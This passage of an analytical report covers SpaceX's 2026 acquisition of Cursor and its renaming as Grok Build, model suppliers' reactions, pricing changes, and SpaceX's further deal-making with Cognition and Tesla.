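Under the agreement, OpenAI's models stay in Grok Build, including the flagship OpenAI had planned to withhold. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the product now carried the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on how others could use its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by both companies had made the agreement possible.

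Neither company explained what the technical progress was. It may be a way to stop SpaceX from storing GPT's answers or training on them, which would fit OpenAI's complaint in August. The companies also had not disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026).

The reversal makes the feud a weaker explanation for the August notice. Musk still ran SpaceX in December, and new safeguards would not have ended a personal quarrel. OpenAI probably worried about distillation, and giving notice would also have given it leverage to demand better terms. It also had its own reasons to return, since it had spent the summer trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and Grok Build gave it another way to offer Astra to large companies.

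### Anthropic and Google rent SpaceX's chips

Anthropic reacted very differently to the purchase than it had to OpenAI's bid for Windsurf. After OpenAI's notice, Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its computing, wrote on X that Cursor had been "a trusted partner of Anthropic since Sonnet 3.5". He promised to keep increasing the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic's website also features Cursor as a customer and includes an interview with Truell about Claude's role in the product.

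Google seems to have made no public statement about Cursor, but Gemini remained available there after OpenAI's notice, according to tbreak. By the time of the renaming, the terminal version of Grok Build supported models from Google and Anthropic and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo.

Anthropic and Google rent computing capacity from SpaceX. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for the equivalent of 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, mostly in Colossus II, according to Wccftech. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on the same pool of capacity it was leasing to the two companies.

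| Supplier | Response to the purchase | Rent paid to SpaceX at the full rate | Models in Grok Build in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gave notice, extended access, then signed a new agreement | None reported | GPT-6 family |
| Anthropic | Promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor | $1.25 billion a month | Claude |
| Google | No public statement | $920 million a month | Gemini |

SpaceX also rents computing capacity to a smaller customer, Reflection, a startup that makes open models. Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 until the end of 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

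At their full rates, the three tenants would pay about $7 billion a quarter in total. They can't all have been paying full rates in the third quarter, because their payments would then have made up all of the AI division's revenue apart from Cursor's, leaving none from X and Grok.

The State of AI argued that these contracts explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. Anthropic needed SpaceX's chips to raise the usage limits on Claude Code, so cutting off Cursor would have meant enforcing its terms against the company that provided those chips, whereas OpenAI had no such contract at risk.

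The argument is plausible, because Anthropic no longer depended much on sales through Cursor. Cursor had once supplied up to half of Anthropic's revenue, but even if it had spent $4 billion a year, all of it on Claude, that would have been less than 9% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. Access to scarce chips was probably worth more to Anthropic than those sales. SpaceX also had a strong reason not to provoke Anthropic, whose full rent was several times Cursor's revenue.

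Three suppliers are too few to prove that rent explains why only one gave notice, particularly since Musk had also sued that one. Google, an investor in Anysphere, was also due SpaceX shares in the merger if it still held its stake, but the same was true of OpenAI.

### Could SpaceX favour Grok and keep the others?

SpaceX loses customers if Cursor offers fewer models, and it loses margin if customers choose Claude or GPT, because it has to pay a competitor. It can reduce the second loss without removing any models by making Grok the easiest or cheapest choice.

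Price already gives Cursor users a reason to choose SpaceX's Grok over rival models. An agent job might use a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At September 2026 list prices, the $20 of model use in Anysphere's 2025 Pro plan would pay for eight such jobs with Grok 4.7, four with GPT-5.6 Sol or one with Claude Fable 5.1. SpaceX also decides which model Cursor picks in Auto mode.

Model makers know that default settings are valuable. In *The Power of Defaults*, Palazzolo described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google courting the developers of apps such as Cursor. A default that sent most routine work to Grok would take sales from all three companies, even if their models all remained available. Such a default would be harder for users to notice, and for suppliers to object to, than a missing model.

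This gives suppliers a reason to build up their own coding agents, whatever SpaceX promises. Even if they lost most of their sales through Grok Build, they could still be sending it requests that show how their best models handle difficult work.

### Did customers leave?

Cursor was losing some customers to Anthropic months before SpaceX owned it, so the ownership can't have been their reason for leaving. Bratton reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that many companies moved to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often in place of Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

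The research firm YipitData examined US consumers' receipts from roughly the same period, comparing 324 people who cancelled Cursor between July 2025 and January 2026 with 1,125 paying users who did not. It warned that the subscriptions people took out did not prove they had replaced Cursor with Claude.

From September 2025 to February 2026, 37.4% of Cursor's paying users in the panel also paid Anthropic directly, and 10.7% paid OpenAI. More than a third of Cursor's subscribers could therefore have cancelled and kept using Claude. Only 5.1% of Anthropic's paying users also paid for Cursor. The 37.4% and the 5.1% are the same people, so the panel had about seven times as many Anthropic customers as Cursor customers. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Cursor, many of Cursor's users would already have another way to use it, while few of Anthropic's direct customers would miss having it there.

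No comparable figures on cancellations have appeared since the purchase. Cursor's revenue from mid-August to the end of September was higher than its June rate, so the notice did not cause a sudden collapse. But customers on annual contracts could not have left that quickly, and other customers had little reason to hurry while OpenAI's existing models still worked.

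## What became of Cursor inside SpaceX?

SpaceX changed Cursor's name and prices much more than it changed the editor. Cursor kept its name for 108 days under SpaceX's ownership, then became the desktop app of Grok Build on November 30. By then, SpaceX had moved new customers to a joint subscription with Grok and X.

### What the companies promised

Neither company promised in their announcements of June 16 and August 14 that Cursor would stay independent. In June, SpaceX still treated Cursor and Grok Build as two products, writing on X that the jointly trained model would come out "in Cursor and Grok Build soon", in a post SpyCoder771 shared in *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor*. Cursor told users in its own post to expect significant improvements soon, Hall reported in *SpaceX Purchases Cursor, a Claude Code and OpenAI Codex Competitor*. The joint model, Grok 4.5, arrived three weeks later.

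On August 9, PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) relayed a report that employees had learned SpaceX would probably phase out the Cursor name. Five days later, Cursor still used the name when it announced that the deal had closed: "Cursor will be one place where that intelligence becomes useful".

The Cursor team also wrote of "keeping the work familiar". This probably referred to the team's purpose rather than a promise not to change the product, because the next sentence is about helping people spend less time writing code. The renaming therefore didn't break a clear promise, but Cursor had left out something its users would have wanted to know.

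Its promise of "more capable models at lower cost" was easier to check. Grok 4.7 was better than Grok 4.6 and cost the same per token. Whether customers paid less depended on which models they used, especially after SpaceX changed the subscriptions in October.

Cursor's shorter post on X on closing day more accurately described what followed. In it, Cursor said its team would join SpaceX's AI division and help improve Grok Build, Grok Bot and other products.

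### Musk, the founders and the staff

Musk joined a video meeting of Cursor's whole staff on the day the purchase closed. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, he told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. Grok 4.6 had come out two days earlier, but Musk evidently didn't think it was enough to catch up. He seems to have wanted the team as much for Grok as for the editor.

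The change of directors at closing settled who controlled Anysphere, but not who would run Cursor day to day. The Cursor team did not name a leader when it announced the closing.

Truell was still speaking for Cursor two weeks later, when he answered OpenAI's notice. Since then, neither company appears to have announced new titles for him, Sualeh Asif or Aman Sanger, or said that any of them has left. It is unclear whether Truell reports to Musk, as the two Cursor leaders who moved to xAI earlier in the year did.

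The merger agreement protects employees' pay and benefits for one year, until August 14, 2027. Clauses like this usually cover people only while they work for the company, so they don't prevent layoffs. Unvested share awards give most employees a stronger reason to stay.

Four months is too short to judge whether those incentives work. They will probably face a harder test from mid-February 2027, when people who received SpaceX shares at closing may be able to start selling them. Departures are a real risk, since all 11 of Musk's cofounders at xAI had left within about three years.

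### Grok Bot and a joint subscription

SpaceX began selling a Grok product through Cursor before it owned the company. Its AI division launched Grok Bot in the summer of 2026 as a general-purpose agent for office work. Each user gets one or more agents, which work on their own cloud computers and sign in to the user's apps and websites. Customers downloaded Grok Bot from Cursor's links and paid for it through Cursor's plans.

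On October 12 SpaceX introduced the X Subscription, which covers Grok, Cursor and X. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares its monthly prices with those of the old Cursor plans. The pairs below are the closest matches, and the new prices exclude tax.

| Old Cursor plan | Price | Closest new plan | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | Free | Free | Free |
| Pro | $20 | Premium | $30 |
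| Pro+ | $60 | Super | $100 |
| Ultra | $200 | Ultra | $200 |
| Teams Standard | $40 a person | Teams with a Premium seat | $30 a person |
| Teams Premium | $120 a person | Teams with a Super seat | $100 a person |

SpaceX promised at least twice as much coding with Grok and Composer as the comparable old plan allowed. A programmer who uses only those models and moves from Pro to Premium pays 50% more for at least double the use. But the allowance is weekly, and Grok chats and Grok Bot tasks also count toward it.

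Programmers who prefer Claude are worse off under the new plans. The old paid plans included some use of other companies' models, but the new ones charge the list price for them from the first request. A programmer who runs three agent jobs a month on Claude Opus 5, at $6.25 each, would have paid $20 in total on the old Pro plan if it still included $20 of model use, as it did in 2025. On Premium, the same programmer would pay $48.75.

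New customers can also buy a cheaper plan, Plus, for $8 a month. It offers only Grok models and Composer 2.5, and subscribers can't get around that limit by connecting their own accounts with other model makers.

Teams and large companies on the new contracts pay an extra 25 cents per million tokens for many outside models, even if they use their own API keys. In Cornelißen's example, a team that uses 400 million tokens a month pays an extra $100. A team of ten would save that much by moving from the old Standard seats to the new Premium ones, so the fee would cancel the saving, and the team would still have to pay for the models.

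Grok 4.5 uses about 1.9 million tokens per coding task, so 400 million tokens would cover about 210 tasks, or roughly one per person per working day, which is not an extreme amount of use.

The fee also applies to cached tokens, text that a model has already processed and that suppliers usually charge much less to process again. Agents generate many of these tokens. If a supplier charged 50 cents per million cached tokens, SpaceX's fee would raise the cost by half.

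SpaceX had therefore favoured Grok without removing Claude or Gemini from Cursor. Existing subscribers, however, could keep their old prices and features.

### Two coding tools under one name

Before November 30, "Grok Build" meant only SpaceX's terminal tool, so earlier reviews and instructions may describe a different program. The terminal tool now runs on a further developed version of Cursor's harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that the desktop app keeps Cursor's logo. SpaceX said that the editor and users' agent sessions would work as before.

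The most urgent change for teams was in how they called Cursor from other apps. An employee of the online shop could mention @Cursor in Slack, a workplace messaging app, and ask it to make shipping free for orders over $50. SpaceX told customers to write @Build instead from December 7, both in Slack and in GitHub, Linear and Jira, which programmers use to track code and tasks.

Cornelißen advised teams to search for the old name in templates, bots and internal guides, because SpaceX hadn't said what would happen to @Cursor after that date. Automated scripts needed no change if they used the command "agent", which never contained the brand name.

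The terminal tool's import feature for Claude Code users needs more care. It copies permissions, connections to other software, and environment variables, which are stored settings that sometimes include passwords or access keys. Cornelißen recommended looking for such secrets before importing and checking the copied permissions afterwards.

### A rewritten window for managing agents

SpaceX also rewrote the Agents Window, where a programmer supervises several agents at once. At the online shop, one agent might work on the shipping rule while a second repairs the login page and a third updates the tests. The programmer needs to see which agents are working, which need input and which have finished.

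The old window, like the rest of Cursor, used the core of Visual Studio Code. Microsoft designed that core for people who open and edit files themselves, and much of it is unnecessary for supervising agents. The new window doesn't use that core, so SpaceX can design the window more freely but has to maintain more of the code itself.

Reports differ on how much SpaceX rewrote and how much faster the result is. Faisal said SpaceX rewrote all of Grok Build from scratch, making it three to ten times faster and reducing its memory use. AlternativeTo and Cornelißen mentioned only a rewrite of the Agents Window, which they said now responds three times as fast. Their account of what was rewritten is more likely, since the editor kept many of its original features.

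Faisal and Cornelißen attributed the speed figures to SpaceX, and no independent measurements seem to have appeared in the first week. Outsiders could test the window themselves because SpaceX had released it as an open beta, an unfinished version that anyone can try.

Even if the figures are right and the window is three times as fast, agents finish their work only slightly sooner. If a programmer clicks 20 times during a ten-minute job and waits 0.3 seconds after each click, the waiting adds up to six seconds, which the faster window would cut to two. The model and the tests take up most of the other time. The faster window does make the product more pleasant to use, particularly with many agents running.

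SpaceX said that Grok Build's own agents did much of the rewriting, and that a small team of engineers, project managers and designers finished in a few weeks what they had first expected to take several months. This is believable for a team that builds coding agents and knows their weaknesses. But it is weak evidence of how much time agents save, because the team's early estimate may have been too long and the window was still in beta when SpaceX announced it.

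*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) argued that checking agents' work is becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-assisted programming. Five agents that each finish a change every 20 minutes produce 15 changes an hour, but a programmer who spends ten minutes reviewing each change can check only six an hour. Running more agents would lengthen the queue unless the programmer reviewed less carefully or had better review tools. Anysphere bought Graphite in 2025 for this reason, and Graphite's review software may prove more useful to Grok Build's customers than a faster interface.

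### How did customers react?

The early response to the new name came mostly from commentators, and there was little evidence of what customers did. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral among AI models. The new name advertises one company's models. That probably matters less to existing users, who know what the product offers, than to companies still choosing a tool, which might assume Grok Build runs only Grok.

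SpaceX's documentation may have added to that impression. On December 1 its list of available models left out OpenAI's, although AlternativeTo reported that users still had access to them.

The well-known endorsements of Cursor are too old to show how it fared inside SpaceX. The National noted that when SpaceX announced the purchase in June, Cursor's website carried praise from Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Ten weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor.

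Cursor's revenue for August and September can't show how customers reacted to the new name either, because SpaceX hadn't introduced it yet. The fourth-quarter results will include only one month under the new name, and customers on annual contracts may not decide whether to leave until well into 2027.

Most existing customers had little reason to act at once, since they could keep their old plans and only needed to replace @Cursor with @Build. Cornelißen advised them not to rush into the X Subscription, because customers who switch can't go back, even with help from SpaceX's support staff. SpaceX hadn't said whether the renaming changed business customers' contracts, so Cornelißen suggested that businesses find out which company they now had a contract with and which other companies would handle their data.

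## Was Cursor the first of a series of AI acquisitions by SpaceX?

By early December 2026, Anysphere was the only AI company SpaceX was known to have bought since its listing. SpaceX had settled the price in April, before it went public, so it chose Anysphere before it had money from the offering. It had already bought another AI company, xAI, in February.

In the second half of the year, SpaceX reportedly tried to buy Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, and it was discussing a merger with Tesla, which makes most of its money from cars but also has large AI projects.

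| Company | Date in 2026 | Price | Payment | Purpose | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | Signed June 16, closed August 14 | $60 billion | SpaceX shares | Coding tools for business customers | Completed |
| Cognition | Reported August 19 | None reported | None reported | Customers and technology | Cognition did not engage |
| Tesla | Talks confirmed October 20 | No terms announced | Shares, according to press reports | Chips, robotics and a single company for Musk to run | Under negotiation |

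In June, SpaceX agreed to rent computing infrastructure to the startup Reflection, a deal described in *SpaceX expands AI infrastructure business with US$6.3 billion Reflection AI deal* (Chen, 2026). SpaceX was the seller, so this was not another acquisition. Reflection would pay $6.3 billion if it stayed until the end of 2029, but only about $900 million if it gave notice as soon as the contract allowed.

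### The approach to Cognition

Bloomberg reported SpaceX's approach to Cognition five days after SpaceX completed the Anysphere purchase, though SpaceX may have made it earlier. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, replied the same day that the company was "not for sale and we haven't been talking". Bloomberg also described continuing discussions about working together, possibly with Cognition using SpaceX's chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition*, noted that the two accounts don't quite match. Both could be accurate if Wu meant only that the companies hadn't discussed a sale.

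SpaceX's interest in Cognition is the best evidence that it wanted to keep buying AI companies. SpaceX already owned Cursor, a popular coding tool, so it probably wanted something from Cognition that Cursor didn't provide. Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace use Cognition's Devin, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the company's commercial progress interested SpaceX as much as its technology. Forrester had identified selling to large companies as Grok's weakness.

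Cognition would have been expensive. It had raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation in May, and by August it was in early talks to raise money at $40 billion or more, at least two-thirds of Anysphere's price. Antitrust officials might also have examined a second purchase more closely, because by late August SpaceX owned Cursor, which competes directly with Cognition's Devin.

SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere began with an agreement on computing capacity, so a similar agreement with Cognition might lead to another offer. But the April contracts with Anysphere included an option to buy the company, and no such option has been reported for Cognition. Anthropic and Google also rent SpaceX's chips, and neither appears to be for sale to SpaceX.

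Stanciuc connected the approach to a target Musk had given his staff, that AI would bring in more revenue than rockets by September, which Stanciuc thought would require business customers. But the AI division had already passed the rocket business, with $2.56 billion in revenue from April to June against $962 million. Renting out data centres was enough to put it ahead. According to SpaceX (2026), new computing contracts supplied $1.6 billion of the division's $1.74 billion increase over the previous quarter. Gerut reported that AI revenue passed Starlink's too in the third quarter. SpaceX may still have wanted Cognition's customers, but it didn't need them to meet Musk's target.

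### Merger talks with Tesla

The idea of merging with Tesla is older than the Cursor deal. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026) reported on January 30 that SpaceX was considering a merger with either company, and that some investors were pushing for Tesla. SpaceX bought xAI within days and put off a merger with Tesla.

Musk again raised the idea of a merger between Tesla and SpaceX on October 20, the day SpaceX published its third-quarter results. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*, reported that both companies had formed special committees of directors at shareholders' request to explore a merger. Musk pointed to the companies' overlapping work on robotics and chip design. He also said a merger wasn't certain, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*.

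In the companies' next quarterly filings, Tesla described a review of closer ties that might include a merger, and SpaceX said its committee had not reached a decision, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). On November 24 the Financial Times put the companies' combined value at $3.5 trillion, which would make a merger the largest in history. By November 30 the Wall Street Journal was reporting that they could agree on an all-stock merger before the end of the year, according to Pritchard's *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (2026). SatNews' *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid AI and Chip Push* (2026) also described the talks as advancing.

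AI is part of the case for merging Tesla and SpaceX. Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge?* mentions a joint venture with Intel to develop AI chips, and expects Tesla to help SpaceX build data centres in orbit. Tesla already sells batteries and solar panels to SpaceX. Morningstar gives particular weight to Musk's wish to run everything as one company. He could then move Tesla's software developers to SpaceX's AI projects with fewer governance problems, because they would be working for the same shareholders.

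A merger with Tesla would serve a different aim from the Cursor deal, which brought in an outside business. The merger would mostly combine businesses that Musk already runs, as the xAI merger did.

### What did the listing change?

The listing made SpaceX's shares easier to use as payment, because sellers no longer had to rely on a private estimate of the shares' value. The offering also raised $85.7 billion, and on June 26 SpaceX raised another $25 billion by selling bonds due between 2031 and 2056. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly. Paying cash for Anysphere would have used 60% of that.

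Borrowing the $60 billion would also have been expensive. SpaceX pays an average of 5.855% a year on its bonds. At that rate, the interest would be about $3.5 billion a year, or three-quarters of Cursor's annualised revenue just after the purchase. Lenders might have wanted a higher rate for that much more debt. New shares carry no interest and SpaceX never has to repay them, but they dilute existing shareholders.

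The dilution depends on the share price. Suppose SpaceX had agreed to pay $40 billion in shares for a company like Cognition. At the June 16 closing price of $201.80, it would have issued about 198 million shares. At the August 5 price of about $108, it would have issued about 370 million, diluting existing shareholders nearly twice as much.

A high share price therefore gives managers a reason to buy companies, especially if they suspect the price won't last. Fortune (2026) made this argument about Tesla in May, before the listing, writing that Musk could use SpaceX's "inflated shares as currency". By December the shares had fallen slightly below the offering price, so the incentive was weaker than in June, but some of it remained if Morningstar was right that a share was worth only $62.

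With Tesla, the relative price of the two companies matters more. If SpaceX's share price fell by half and Tesla's didn't, SpaceX would have to offer twice as many of its shares for each Tesla share, but if both fell by half, the number would stay the same. SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion in early December, so the reported total implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion for Tesla. To buy Tesla at that price, SpaceX would have to issue almost 13 billion shares, about 28 times as many as it committed to the Anysphere deal.

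David Trainer, who runs the research group New Constructs, told Fortune that a merger was "the only way to bail out Tesla shareholders", because Tesla's profits were shrinking while its valuation kept growing. SpaceX's shareholders would pay for that bailout only if Tesla is more overpriced than SpaceX. If the market overvalues both by the same proportion, an exchange of shares is fair to both sides.

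US rules also generally require SpaceX, as a listed company, to report a major agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days. SpaceX published its merger agreement with Anysphere under those rules. Companies usually don't have to disclose early talks, which is why the approach to Cognition became public through Bloomberg instead of a filing. They can also leave small purchases unannounced. A $500 million startup would cost less than 0.03% of SpaceX's market value, so SpaceX may have bought some small AI companies that nobody has reported.

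### Where did the money go?

SpaceX planned to use its cash mostly to build things. In commentary on the second-quarter results, the chief financial officer named Starship, Starlink's satellites and the AI platform as places to invest, within a "disciplined long-term capital allocation framework". The commentary included no budget for acquisitions and no minimum return on them, so it is hard to see which deals the framework would rule out. SpaceX was equally general about the bonds, which it said would fund "long-term growth initiatives".

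SpaceX's reason for buying Anysphere was to "accelerate the AI enterprise opportunity", meaning sales of AI to businesses. The approach to Cognition fits that aim, but one completed purchase and one failed approach are weak evidence of a general policy of buying AI companies.

The spending on data centres and chips is much easier to see. The AI division's capital spending rose from $749 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $15.83 billion a year later, when it made up 86% of SpaceX's total. Over the same year, the power rating of its computing equipment rose from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts.

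The AI division's capital spending was about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. SpaceX paid almost no cash for Anysphere, so nearly all the cash it is known to have spent on expanding its AI business went into data centres and equipment.

But shareholders paid in shares as well as cash. The $60 billion in shares for Anysphere was 50% more than the division's capital spending over those nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the division's capital spending for 2026 will be about $56 billion, slightly less than the price of Anysphere. A second purchase of that size would have made acquisitions SpaceX's largest AI expense by far, even if its cash balance hardly changed.

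### Who can stop a deal?

Musk can decide any matter that needs a SpaceX shareholder vote. The company has Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. In its June prospectus, SpaceX calculated that Musk would have about 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the banks bought all the extra shares they were offered, which they did. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, so Musk can choose most of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes.

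This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed. Controlled companies can skip some of the usual protections for outside shareholders, such as the requirement that most directors be independent. SpaceX said it intended to use some of these exemptions.

SpaceX could make many acquisitions without a shareholder vote. Nasdaq generally requires one when a company buys another business by issuing new shares equal to at least 20% of its existing total. For SpaceX, that was about 2.7 billion shares in October, worth around $360 billion at the early December price. The Anysphere purchase, at about 3.5%, was far below the threshold, and a purchase of Cognition would have been too.

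A merger with Tesla would almost certainly need a vote at SpaceX, but Musk could win it alone unless the company also asked for the approval of its other shareholders. Tesla's shareholders have more power, and Musk, despite his large stake, has far less control there than he has at SpaceX. Pritchard points out that the merger would need the support of half of all Tesla's shares, including those whose owners don't vote. If 75% of the shares were voted, two-thirds of those would have to be in favour.

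The special committees are meant to deal with Musk's position on both sides. The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026) names the five directors negotiating without him: Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla, and Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX. Such committees can get a fairer price than Musk would by negotiating with himself, but they can't fully remove his influence, because Botha and Glein sit on a board whose majority he can elect. Anysphere was a simpler case in this respect, since Musk led only the buyer and Anysphere's owners had a strong incentive to bargain for a high price.

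No shareholder lawsuit or organised campaign against the Anysphere purchase seems to have surfaced by early December. That is weak evidence that shareholders approved, because they had no vote on the purchase and Musk could have outvoted them anyway. Suing may also be difficult. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. If SpaceX has set the minimum at 3%, a shareholder or group would need about $54 billion of shares to bring such a case.
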